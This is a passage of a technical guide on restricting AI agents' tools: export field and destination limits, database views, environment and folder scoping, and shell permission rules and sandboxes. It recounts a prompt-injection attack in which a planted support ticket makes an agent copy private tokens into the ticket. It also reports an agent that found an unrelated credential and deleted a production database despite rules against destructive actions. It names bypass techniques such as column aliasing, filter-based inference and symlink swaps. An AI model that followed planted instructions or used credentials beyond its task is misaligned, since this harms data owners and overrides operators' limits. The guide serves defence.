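The role that runs the agent's queries is read-only, but it can read every column of three tables, and the agent can pass on whatever it reads. `export_customers(fields, filter, destination)` is designed to send customer records elsewhere, so it needs limits on both which fields the file contains and where the file goes.

Limiting only the fields or only the recipient can still expose customer data. Suppose the shop sends delivery details to its courier every evening. If a rule restricts only the fields, the agent can send every customer's name and home address to a stranger. The courier may receive dates of birth it doesn't need if the rule restricts only the recipient.

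Even both limits together can fail if the shop writes them as two separate lists. Suppose the shop's accountant needs each customer's country and total spending. If the shop adds `total_spent` to its list of permitted fields and the accountant to its list of permitted destinations, the agent may now send spending figures to the courier. The shop needs a list of fields for each destination. Let *F* be the set of requested fields, *d* the destination and *A*<sub>d</sub> the fields that *d* may receive. The rule allows an export only if

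*F* ≠ ∅ and *F* ⊆ *A*<sub>d</sub>.

The first condition is needed because an empty set is a subset of every set, and some tools treat an empty list of fields as a request for every field.

### An allow list of eight or a deny list of four

Suppose the customer table has 12 columns:

| For the courier | Columns |
|---|---|
| Allowed | `first_name`, `last_name`, `company`, `street`, `unit`, `city`, `postcode`, `country` |
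| Blocked | `email`, `date_of_birth`, `total_spent`, `staff_notes` |

An allow list of the first eight columns and a deny list of the last four permit the same exports. Then a developer adds a thirteenth column, `bank_account`, so that the shop can pay refunds by bank transfer. The allow list still permits eight columns, but the deny list now permits nine, so the next file for the courier may include bank details. Nobody edited the policy, so a tool that compares policy versions would not detect the change.

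The allow list can also withhold a field that the courier needs. If the new column were `delivery_instructions`, the agent couldn't export it until somebody updated the list. But the courier would soon ask for the missing instructions, whereas it might never mention a file that contained too much.

Some products work more like a deny list. In BigQuery, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to column-level access control*, an administrator attaches a tag to each sensitive column, and only users with permission for that tag can read the column. A new column has no such protection until somebody tags it. Overwriting a table with query results also removes its tags, unless the command supplies a schema that includes them.

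### Ways around a list of names

The agent might use an asterisk to ask for all columns. A deny list that compares names will let this through, because `*` isn't one of the four blocked names, while an allow list will refuse it. BigQuery instead works out which columns the asterisk covers. If the user lacks access to any of them, the query fails with an error that lists those columns, so an agent can exclude them and run the query again without guessing.

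A column can also appear under another name. If the export tool pastes `fields` into an SQL statement, the entry `email AS company` puts email addresses under the heading "company". A deny list that compares whole entries misses this, as does a check of only the finished file's headings. Both also miss a computed column, such as the year taken from `date_of_birth`. The export tool should accept only plain column names. If people need calculations, the database can trace them to their source columns. The SQL Server database can mask a column, replacing its values in query results. According to Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking*, it also masks any expression that refers to that column.

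An allow list can still let unintended data through when a field contains a nested record. Suppose `company` holds the firm's name, its tax number and the owner's mobile number. A rule that permits `company` permits all three, and it would also permit a fourth item, which a developer can add without adding a column. The tool should give each item its own name, such as `company.name`, and build the file only from items on the list.

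A filter can reveal a blocked value that never appears in the file. Microsoft gives an example in which a user can't see salaries because the database shows them all as 0. The user asks for employees who earn more than 99,999 and less than 100,001. The query returns two names, each with a salary of 0, and the user now knows what both people earn. Similarly, the shop's agent could export only names but filter on `date_of_birth`. Each export shows whether a given customer was born before a chosen date, so it can halve the range of possible dates. A century has about 36,500 days, so 16 exports are enough to find the exact date of birth.

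The filter therefore needs its own list of columns, which can differ from the file's list. For example, the evening export might select orders by dispatch date without including that date in the file. The filter should also have a fixed structure of column, comparison and value, because a rule can't reliably pick column names out of free text.

### Named entities instead of SQL

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server that gives requests this kind of structure. It has seven fixed tools, including `read_records`. The operator chooses which tables, views and stored procedures (programs saved in the database) agents may use, and Microsoft calls each of these an entity. To read data, the model names an entity, the fields it wants and a filter, and the server writes the SQL. The operator can include or exclude fields for each role. For the courier export, the permission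 could look like this:

```json
{
  "role": "courier_export",
  "actions": [{
    "action": "read",
    "fields": {
      "include": ["first_name", "last_name", "company", "street",
                  "unit", "city", "postcode", "country"]
    }
  }]
}
```

According to Microsoft's *Authorization and roles in Data API builder*, the software underlying the server gives a role no access to an entity until the operator grants it, and rejects any request that refers to an excluded column. Microsoft describes the rejection for the software's REST and GraphQL interfaces and says that the same field rules apply to the MCP tools. The shop should still test whether `read_records` allows filtering or sorting by `date_of_birth`, since either could reveal it.

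The sample commands in Microsoft's announcement are a poor starting point for customer data. They add a table called `Customers` and grant every action on it to the `anonymous` role, which covers callers who haven't logged in.

Microsoft left out a tool that turns plain-language questions into SQL because models make subtle mistakes in complex queries. This makes the agent less flexible, as the shop's narrow tools do. `read_records` works on one table or view at a time, so Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* recommends a view for queries that combine tables.

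### What a check on the request misses

A rule on the request runs before the tool does, so it can check which columns the agent asked for but not what the tool will output. If a customer had typed a door code into `unit`, or a bug in the tool added `email` to every file, the arguments would look the same.

In AWS's AgentCore, ordinary policy conditions can use only a tool's inputs. The tool's output is available only to guardrails, which are classifiers that score text for problems such as personal data. AWS added guardrails to AgentCore's policies in June 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

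In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested a policy that withholds a response if it scores above 0.5 for containing an email address. An ordinary reply came through, and a reply with an email address produced an error instead. But when the agent streamed its reply in pieces, the policy blocked everything. The scores can also vary between identical requests. In a test of a different filter, the gateway blocked the same threat, written in Japanese, three times out of four.

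Such a policy checks the output after the action has finished. For an export, the courier already has the file by then, and the policy can only keep the tool's reply from the agent. The shop has to check the finished file inside the export tool, before the tool sends it. This kind of policy suits `run_query` better, because the gateway can hold back the result before it reaches the agent.

The filter can be ordinary code instead of a classifier. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors, which are operator-written code that the gateway runs before or after a call. The shop could write one that deletes every item whose name isn't on the allow list. This would remove the stray `email` column but not the door code, which only a check on the values could find.

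### Views and column privileges

When the agent writes its own SQL, a rule on the request would have to work out every column that the query uses. The database does this anyway, so the field limit belongs there. One way to set it is a view:

```sql
CREATE VIEW sales.courier_export AS
  SELECT first_name, last_name, company, street,
         unit, city, postcode, country
  FROM sales.customers;

GRANT SELECT ON sales.courier_export TO export_reader;
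```

The `export_reader` role needs permission for the view but not for the table beneath it, as PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* explains. A thirteenth column added to the table doesn't appear in the view. Queries on the view also can't filter by `date_of_birth`, because the view doesn't include that column.

A view can also blank out a value in some rows. In PostgreSQL's example, an office assistant can look up phone numbers except those marked private. To hide whole rows, such as those of customers who had objected to data sharing, the shop would also need to turn on the view's `security_barrier` option. Otherwise PostgreSQL might run a function from the agent's query on the hidden rows before removing them, and the function could disclose their contents. Even with the option on, a user can learn a little about hidden rows from how long queries take.

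Column privileges restrict fields in a similar way without a view. The shop can grant SELECT on named columns of a table, and PostgreSQL then rejects any query that uses another column, even in a filter. This works only if the role has no table-wide grant, since that would cover every column. The shop should therefore replace the table-wide grants it gave the `run_query` role with grants on the columns needed to answer staff questions.

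### Limiting the destination

The strictest rule for a destination names one exact address, such as `manifests@courier.example`. It should match the whole value, so the agent can't add a second address after a comma. Somebody has to update the rule if the courier changes its address.

A rule can instead accept any address at the courier's domain. This saves maintenance, but it lets the agent write to everyone who has a mailbox there. It is also easy to get wrong. A rule that looks for `courier.example` anywhere in the value accepts `courier.example@attacker.example`, and one that checks only the ending accepts `anna@notcourier.example`. The rule should require everything after the @ sign to match the permitted domain exactly. Domain rules don't help with public email providers, where an attacker can open an account.

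With a directory, the model passes a short name such as "courier" and trusted code looks up the address. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between identifying a permitted recipient and adding a new one. In their example, a trusted directory lists Alice as the approved contact at a partner firm. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would be a new disclosure, and the instruction doesn't count as approval. Only staff should be able to edit the directory. If another tool lets the agent update a partner's contact details, the agent can redirect the export without changing `destination`.

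### What an email to a permitted recipient can contain

The field limits on `export_customers` don't apply to `send_email`, so the agent could read a date of birth with one tool and then email it to the courier. *AgentRaft* (2026) calls this "data over-exposure", as when an agent reads a file and puts more of it into an email than the user intended.

Models can send private data unnecessarily even when there is no attacker. *ToolMinimize* (2026) gave models 20 realistic tasks and found that 81% to 88% of their tool calls contained at least one private item that the task didn't need. Instructing the models to protect privacy helped, but even GPT-4o, which then did best, still included such an item in more than a third of its calls. Newer models may be more careful than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the shop shouldn't count on it.

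A scan of the message body can catch data with a regular format, such as card numbers, but is likely to miss a birthday written out in words or a customer's number hidden in a link. Limiting what the agent can read is more reliable, because the agent can't disclose a date of birth that no tool has given it. If a customer's session can read only that customer's records, an email to that customer can't contain data from anyone else's records.

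### Data that leaves through a support ticket

Outsiders can also receive data without any email or export. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis described such an attack on a developer who uses Supabase's MCP server with Cursor, an AI code editor. It works as follows:

1. The attacker files a support ticket. Its text tells the agent to read a private table, `integration_tokens`, and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
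2. The developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the planted text and may follow it. It selects the rows of `integration_tokens` and inserts them into `support_messages`.
4. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

The agent's permissions cover all of these calls, because it may read tables and add messages. Customers can see what the agent writes to the `support_messages` table, so the table is in effect a destination for data, but an inventory limited to email and web addresses would omit it.

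Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, calls this an example of his "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data to the attacker. Most such attacks need several MCP servers to supply all three conditions, but Supabase's server can supply them alone.

The agent connected as `service_role`, which ignores row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that MCP doesn't bypass this protection, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. The result is the same for the developer, because the protection didn't apply to the account in use. Supabase also says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

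Read-only mode would have stopped this attack at the insertion because, as Willison explains, it removes the agent's ability to send data out through the database. The agent can still read `integration_tokens` and follow the instructions in the ticket. If it has an email tool, or web access through a shell, the tokens can leave that way. Willison still considers the risk of a read-only connection enormous, and Supabase calls prompt injection its main concern even in that mode.

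Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any instructions in the results, and had experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase now recommends that users approve each call by hand, but warns that they get tired of this and that an attacker may push the harmful part of a call off the screen. Its main advice is "Never connect AI agents directly to production data."

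The shop can't follow that advice completely, since a support agent has to look up real orders. But it can avoid combining all three of Willison's ingredients in one session. In customer chats, the fixed queries return only that customer's records, so a planted instruction can't make the agent collect anyone else's data. In staff sessions, where the agent has `run_query`, it should have no tool that emails outsiders or replies to tickets, and the staff member can pass on the results.

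## Keeping an agent to one environment, project or folder

The shop wants its agent to try changes in staging and never in production, but `apply_config(environment, change)` can make the same change in either. Some limits therefore restrict only where an operation takes effect. Operators need similar limits when an agent may work in only one cloud project or edit only one folder.

These limits are easy to get wrong because a call contains a name, such as "staging" or `docs/plan.txt`, but its effect depends on the system or file the name points to.

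### Three ways to hold a tool to staging

The shop could write a rule that allows `apply_config` only when `environment` is "staging", bind the argument to "staging", or give the tool's server a credential, such as an access key, that works only in staging. All three give the same result for an ordinary call, but they differ when something goes wrong. In the table, the tool treats a missing environment as production.

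| Limit | Model omits `environment` | Resource ID belongs to production | Agent finds a broader credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that allows only "staging" | Refused | Changes production | Agent can bypass the tool |
| Argument bound to "staging" | Changes staging | Changes production | Agent can bypass the tool |
| Credential valid only in staging | Refused | Refused | Agent can bypass the tool |

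A rule that only refused "production" would let through a call that omitted `environment`.

For the second case, suppose `change` includes the ID of a production server, `web-17`, and the agent sends that ID with the label "staging". If the tool finds the server by its ID and ignores the label, neither the rule nor the binding prevents the change. The staging credential does, because it gives no rights over `web-17`.

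The tool's server could also look up the environment that `web-17` belongs to. AC4A, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, takes this approach. The application supplies functions that use a call's operation and arguments to work out which resources the agent needs permission to use. A mistake in one of those functions would make the check wrong.

In the third case, a coding agent with a shell might find an administrator's key in a settings file and use it to contact production directly. No limit on `apply_config` covers that request, and the staging credential doesn't help because the agent isn't using it. The operator has to keep the administrator's key where the agent can't read it.

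The shop should bind the argument and use a staging credential. Binding saves the agent from failed calls, and the credential blocks calls with wrong IDs. But the credential protects production only if the two environments are separate. If they share a database, a staging key that can change it can also damage production.

### A staging task that deleted a production database

The deletion at PocketOS, the rental software company, involved both a misidentified resource and a broad credential. It happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

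1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used a shell command to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request with a volume's ID. That volume held the production database.

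When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the deletion request, which contained a volume ID and no environment.

Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

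Neither a rule on an `environment` argument nor binding that argument would have stopped the deletion, because the request had no such argument and didn't go through a tool where PocketOS could have checked or set one. A staging-only credential would have worked if it had been the only one the agent could find, but not if the account-wide token was still on the disk.

If PocketOS needed the domain token for production domains, even a token limited to one environment would have had to work in production. It could probably still have deleted the volume, because only logins for third-party apps, among the token types Abdelwahab lists, are limited by operation. PocketOS would have needed to store the token somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

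Written instructions didn't help either. Crane says both Cursor's system prompt and the project's rules told the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered all the data. Railway now lets users undo deletions made through its API for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made in its dashboard, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This kind of delay helps even when someone has chosen the wrong token.

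In the Prisma accident three months later, the command did contain the dangerous target, as the address of the supposedly disposable database. A rule that accepted only the addresses of known test databases would have stopped it. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how Prisma has since removed the need for a disposable database. In Prisma 8, each database also stores a marker that records the version of its structure, and a planned change runs only if the marker matches the version it starts from.

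Checking the marker tests the database itself instead of its address, so it catches many wrong connections. But staging and production are sometimes at the same version, and then their markers match. The shop could store the environment's name in each database and have its tools read the name before making a change. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process that holds the production keys from connecting directly.

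### Fixing the project in the server's address

Supabase's MCP server offers a ready-made limit of this kind. The operator adds a project's ID to the address that the agent program connects to:

```
https://mcp.supabase.com/mcp?project_ref=<project-ref>
```

The server then gives access only to that project and withdraws account-level tools, including those that list, create or pause projects. Supabase provides software that prepares the tools' schemas for one kind of client. The software's `projectScoped` option removes the `project_id` argument from those schemas, which makes the project a bound argument.

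If the operator omits `project_ref`, the server gives access to every project the login covers. This is the missing-argument problem again, except that here the operator leaves out the value. A coding agent that can edit the configuration file could also remove the setting, so the file needs protection.

A project can contain more than one environment. Supabase's server offers branching tools by default, including `merge_branch`, which moves changes from a development branch into production. The operator can leave these tools out by listing only the tool groups the agent needs, for example with `features=database,docs`.

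People can use these settings only if the product they connect through offers them. In May 2026, a user reported on Supabase's site that the official connector for Claude had no option for project scoping or read-only mode and, once authorized, had full write access to every project in the organization. The user pointed out that this made the recommended way to connect the least safe. By contrast, Abdelwahab says people who connect to Railway's MCP server choose which workspaces and projects to grant access to when they give consent.

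In August, Supabase (2026) announced that administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans could manage the Claude connector centrally. Each employee's connection covers the projects and permissions that employee already has. This helps companies that set staff permissions carefully, but it limits the agent by person, not by task. If a developer may change production, the agent has that permission even in a session meant only for staging.

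The same problem can arise with a single command-line option. Docker runs programs in isolated containers, and a background service called a daemon carries out its commands. Claude Code normally runs read-only Docker commands without asking for approval, but Anthropic says that in manual mode it asks first if an option such as `-H` or `--context` selects a different daemon. A command without such an option goes to whichever daemon the machine's settings select, so the operator should check that default too.

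### Resolving a path before comparing it

Suppose a coding agent may read only files inside `/work/shop`. This is also its working directory, the folder from which the system interprets relative paths. A check on the path's text can go wrong in several ways:

| Path in the call | File the system opens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `docs/plan.txt` | `/work/shop/docs/plan.txt` | The path means what it appears to mean |
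| `docs/../../payroll.csv` | `/work/payroll.csv` | Each `..` moves up one folder |
| `/work/shop-old/keys.txt` | `/work/shop-old/keys.txt` | The text starts with `/work/shop`, but the folder is a different one |
| `docs/latest.txt` | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | `latest.txt` is a symbolic link, which redirects to another path |
| `plan.txt`, after a move to `/work/hr` | `/work/hr/plan.txt` | The working directory has changed |

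The check therefore has to resolve the path, which means finding the file it leads to, before comparing it with the permitted folder:

1. It joins a relative path to the working directory that the tool will actually use.
2. It goes through the path one part at a time, following each link and moving up at each `..`.
3. It confirms that the result lies inside the permitted folder, comparing whole folder names.

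Step 2 has to follow that order because `..` after a link means the parent of the folder the link leads to. Removing `..` from the text beforehand can therefore give the wrong path.

Claude Code compares both the requested path and the resolved one with its rules. Let *p* be the requested path, *r(p)* the path it resolves to, and *M* the set of paths that a rule matches. Then:

- an allow rule applies only if *p* ∈ *M* and *r(p)* ∈ *M*;
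- a deny rule applies if *p* ∈ *M* or *r(p)* ∈ *M*.

In the table's example, a rule that allows reading `/work/shop` wouldn't cover `docs/latest.txt`, because that file is a link to a location outside the folder. If the operator had denied access to `/home/ana`, that rule would block the link too.

The start of a pattern sets which folder the rule covers. In Claude Code, `//` starts an absolute path, as in `//work/shop/**`, `~/` means the user's home folder, and a single `/` means a folder associated with the settings file. A user who puts `Read(/secrets/**)` in their personal settings to protect a project's `secrets` folder will instead protect `~/.claude/secrets`. The tool name matters too, because Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against an edit. A rule for edits has to use `Edit(docs/**)`.

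These rules cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a script that opens files itself.

### When the target changes after the check

Even a correctly resolved path can point somewhere else by the time the tool opens it. For example, after a check confirms that `docs/plan.txt` is inside the project, another program could replace the `docs` folder with a link to a folder outside the project. The tool would then read a file that nobody approved. When Claude Code opens a file, it confirms that the path still resolves to the approved location. If confirming and opening are separate steps, the path could still change in the brief time between them.

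Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a system called ZTAC that decides on the target itself and checks it again at use. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, describes how it works. The agent runs in a sandbox, a set of limits imposed by the operating system, and can reach files, programs and the network only by sending requests to a separate program called the broker. To read a file, the broker takes these steps:

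1. It resolves the path and records the file's inode number, which identifies the file itself and not its name.
2. It applies the policy to the resolved file.
3. It opens the project folder and walks down to the file one part at a time, failing if it meets a link.
4. It compares the inode number of the file it reached with the recorded one, and fails if they differ.

ZTAC also stops the programs it starts from creating further processes, so no leftover process can swap a folder during a later request. Commey tested the swap ten times in each configuration. It succeeded every time when both the step-by-step walk and the ban on new processes were off, and never when either was on.

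A person's approval can go out of date in the same way. In an early version of ZTAC, after a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, the agent could point the link at a password file and use the same approval to read it. ZTAC now ties each approval to the resolved file and accepts it only once.

Resolving a path doesn't reveal hard links, which are additional names for the same file. ZTAC therefore asks for approval before reading any file with more than one name. It also refuses to start a program while the project contains such a file, which can block harmless work.

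Commey ran 15 attacks on files against several defences. Eleven succeeded against an allow list that accepted only relative paths without `..`, and seven still succeeded after a command sandbox was added. None succeeded against ZTAC, but it held five for a reviewer, who would have to refuse them to block the attacks. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows, while the weaker defences completed everything. One of the failed workflows was a build that needed to start another program.

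The tests used scripted requests and one small Python project, so it's uncertain how much ZTAC would burden a working developer. Its guarantee also doesn't cover changes that a program outside ZTAC's control, such as the developer's editor, makes during a request.

The target of an environment name can change too. Some companies release a new version by swapping staging and production, so the copy that the agent was changing in staging may now be serving customers. If the shop worked this way, the server behind `apply_config` would have to prevent swaps while a change was under way. If the agent's credential belonged to a particular copy, the shop would also have to replace the credential at each swap, or it would start to work in production.

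## Limiting shell commands

The shop's support agent has no shell, but its developers use a coding agent that has one. A shell runs commands written as text, and developers use one to test code, search files and install software. The shell tool's main argument is the command, which is a small program.

A shell is harder to limit than `run_query`. SQL acts on one database, where a role can restrict it, but a shell command can start any program on the machine, and each program has its own options. Different commands can also have the same effect. An agent can delete a folder with `rm`, with an option of `find`, or by running a script whose contents don't appear in the command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on the software around the model, attributes the difficulty more to interpreting a command as the shell will than to the rules themselves.

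### How Claude Code matches a command

Claude Code's shell tool is called Bash, after a common shell. An operator can write rules such as `Bash(npm test *)`, in which the asterisk stands for any text. The parameter rules for structured tools don't work on the command text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a command in this order:

1. It splits the command wherever the shell would start another one, such as at `&&`, `;`, `|` or a new line.
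2. It removes wrappers, which are commands that only run another command. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` becomes `npm test`.
3. It compares each part with the patterns in the rules.
4. It applies the rules that refuse, then those that ask the user, then those that allow.

Suppose the command has parts *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub>. Let *D*, *K* and *A* be the commands that the rules refuse, ask about and allow, and let *R* be the commands that Claude Code itself recognizes as read-only. Then, apart from some special cases, Claude Code:

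- refuses the whole command if any *c*<sub>i</sub> ∈ *D*;
- otherwise asks if any *c*<sub>i</sub> ∈ *K*;
- otherwise runs it without asking if every *c*<sub>i</sub> ∈ *A* ∪ *R*;
- otherwise follows the permission mode, which in manual mode means asking.

The shop's developers might refuse `rm *`, ask about `git push *`, and allow `npm test *` and `git commit *`. In manual mode, these rules give the following results:

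| Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Runs | The rule for `npm test` applies once the wrapper is gone |
| `npm test && git commit -m "Fix"` | Runs | The rules allow both parts |
| `npm test && make` | Asks | No rule covers `make` |
| `npm test && git push` | Asks | One part needs approval |
| `npm test; rm -r build` | Refused | The rules refuse one part |

In Claude Code, rules that block a command or require approval match more broadly than rules that allow one. They apply even to commands nested inside a loop or another command, and they match commands that start by setting any variable. When a command starts by setting a variable, an allow rule matches only if the variable is known to be safe, because some variables change which program runs.

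A refusal also overrides every exception. If the operator refuses `aws *`, a narrower rule that allows `aws s3 ls` has no effect. To permit just that command, the operator should allow it and leave other AWS commands without a rule, so they need approval in manual mode.

The list of wrappers is fixed and leaves out many programs that run other commands. For example, `devbox run` runs a command inside a development environment, so a rule that allows `devbox run *` allows any command, including one that deletes the project. Anthropic advises naming the inner command as well, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`. For some other such programs, such as `watch`, Claude Code won't accept a rule ending in a wildcard as approval.

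Permission for a command doesn't cover the file that receives its output. If the agent runs `npm test > results.txt`, Claude Code checks `results.txt` against the rules for editing files.

### Where to put the wildcard

The text before the first asterisk determines how much a rule permits. In `git log --oneline`, `git` is the program and `log` is the subcommand, which tells it to show the project's history. Moving the asterisk one word to the left makes the permission far broader:

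| Command | What it does | `Bash(git log *)` | `Bash(git *)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git log --oneline` | Lists past changes | Allowed | Allowed |
| `git commit -m "Fix"` | Records a change | No match | Allowed |
| `git clean -f` | Deletes files git isn't tracking | No match | Allowed |
| `git push --force` | Can overwrite the shared history | No match | Allowed |

The broad rule also allows options before the subcommand, and one of these can make git start another program. `Bash(git * main)` has the same problem, although it looks narrower because it ends in a branch name. Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules with an asterisk before the subcommand.

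Even a space matters. `Bash(ls *)` covers only `ls`, but `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files.

The developers may not need a rule for `git log`, since Claude Code already runs read-only git commands without asking for permission. A rule would mainly approve any forms of `git log` that the built-in check classifies as unsafe.

### Commands that only read

Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `find`, that run without approval, so a developer doesn't have to approve every file listing. The operator can't change the set but can add rules to block particular commands or require approval for them.

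A command's name isn't enough to show that it only reads. `find` normally searches for files, but it has options that delete them or run a program on each one. Claude Code asks about these uses in manual mode, even if a rule allows `find *`.

Options can also come from text that doesn't look like an option. When a command contains an unquoted pattern such as `*.ts`, the shell replaces it with the names of matching files before starting the program. The program may then treat one of those names as an option. Claude Code lets `ls *.ts` run because every option of `ls` only reads. It asks before running `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted pattern, because these programs have options that write or execute.

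Two commands that are harmless separately can also be risky together. For example, moving to another folder and then using git there can trigger the project's hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically, so Claude Code requires approval for this combination. It also asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that has more than 10,000 characters.

Several security advisories show how difficult these judgements are. *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, describes a default list of safe commands so permissive that an attacker could use it to read files and send their contents over the network. Version 1.0.4 fixed the problem, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284*.

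Later flaws came from errors in parsing commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) describes one involving `sed`, a text-editing program, that let a supposedly read-only command write files anywhere on the machine. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), errors in parsing a special shell variable and short options could let an attacker run any code. To exploit this reliably, the attacker had to insert text into what the agent was reading. OSV's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) classifies another flaw, in versions before 2.0.55, as faulty input validation and command injection.

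Anthropic corrected these flaws in updates, which operators who have turned off automatic updates have to install by hand. New flaws are likely because the checker has to interpret each command the same way as the shell and every program on its list. Asking for approval when a command is unclear helps only if the checker detects that it is unclear.

### A rule for web addresses

Anthropic warns that patterns that try to limit a command's arguments are fragile. Its example is `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which an operator might write to let `curl`, a program for web requests, contact only GitHub. The pattern doesn't match if the agent:

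- puts an option before the address;
- uses `https` instead of `http`;
- uses a short link that redirects to GitHub;
- stores the address in a variable.

If this is an allow rule, the mismatches mostly cause extra prompts for the developer. A deny rule with a similar pattern would be worse, because any form of the command it missed could run. The pattern can also match too much, since its asterisk matches any options after the address.

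Because of these problems, text rules work better for choosing which commands may run without approval than for preventing a particular effect. Anthropic says that a rule denying a command covers the form the model usually writes but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### Two routes to the network

Claude Code also has a web tool, WebFetch, that takes an address as a separate argument. The rule `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` checks the hostname in that address against `github.com`, so it avoids most of the problems with the `curl` pattern. But limiting WebFetch to one domain achieves little if the agent can still reach other addresses through the shell.

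Refusing `curl` and `wget`, another download program, blocks the most obvious ways for a shell command to reach the network. Package managers and the project's own scripts can also use it, so Anthropic recommends also limiting network access with an operating-system sandbox when the restriction must hold.

An allow rule for a domain in WebFetch also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of allowed domains, but adding a domain to the sandbox's list doesn't restrict WebFetch. According to Anthropic, MCP servers that Claude Code starts on the developer's machine run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. The operator therefore has to limit their tools separately.

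The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its request to Railway from a shell. A sandbox whose list of allowed hosts left out Railway's API would have blocked the request, even though the agent had found a working token.

### What a sandbox can and can't limit

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds. They can't contact a new host until a person or, in auto mode, the classifier approves it. These limits don't depend on the command's wording, and they also cover scripts and other programs that the command starts. Text rules can't do this because they don't restrict what a shell process does once it's running, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

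The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without a network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the developer's private keys. Without a file limit, it could alter files on the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

| | Text rule | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Which commands run, and which need approval | Which files and hosts a running command can reach |
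| Same effect, written another way | May miss it | Applies the same limits |
| Script started by a permitted command | Doesn't check what it does | Applies the same limits |
| Unwanted deletion inside the project | Can stop commands it recognizes | Allows it |
| Sending project code to a permitted host | Can stop commands it recognizes | Allows it |

As the last two rows show, a sandbox can't distinguish wanted effects from unwanted ones inside its boundary. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` may let data leak, because outsiders can have accounts there. By default, the network filter relies on the hostname a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a determined attacker might get past it. An organization that needs a stronger limit can use its own proxy to inspect the traffic.

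By default, sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and access keys. The operator can block those files, but the built-in Read tool runs outside the sandbox, so it needs its own rule for them.

### Using text rules and a sandbox together

A sandbox can replace many requests for approval. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, but rules that block `rm *` or require approval for `git push *` still apply. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Developers who see fewer prompts may pay more attention to the ones that remain.

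However, an old allow rule can undo the sandbox's protection. Some programs fail inside a sandbox, so Claude Code lets the agent retry a command outside it, normally with the user's approval. If an allow rule matches the command, the retry needs no approval. A developer who once allowed `npm *` to avoid prompts may have allowed every npm command to run with full access to the machine.

The shop's developers could use these settings to prevent that:

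```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh"] },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"] }
  }
}
```

The agent can install packages and run tests, while the developers push finished code themselves. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting turns off retries outside the sandbox. Without `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start. The `~/.ssh` directory, which holds private keys, appears twice, once for the Read tool and once for shell commands.

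The agent learns immediately from the rule against `git push *` that it may not push. If it writes the command in a form the rule doesn't match, the sandbox still has no permission to contact the shop's code host. In manual mode, a developer would see a request to approve that host and should refuse it.

Some tools, including Docker, don't work in this sandbox. The operator can exclude commands from it, but excluded commands run with the developer's full access. Excluding `docker compose *` is risky because that command follows instructions in a project file, which the agent may be able to edit. Anthropic advises keeping such exclusions narrow.

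Organizations also need to check who can change the limits. The University of Vermont notes that users can't override centrally managed deny rules, but can expand what the sandbox may read. Anthropic provides a separate setting that prevents users from expanding this access.

### How Codex writes its rules

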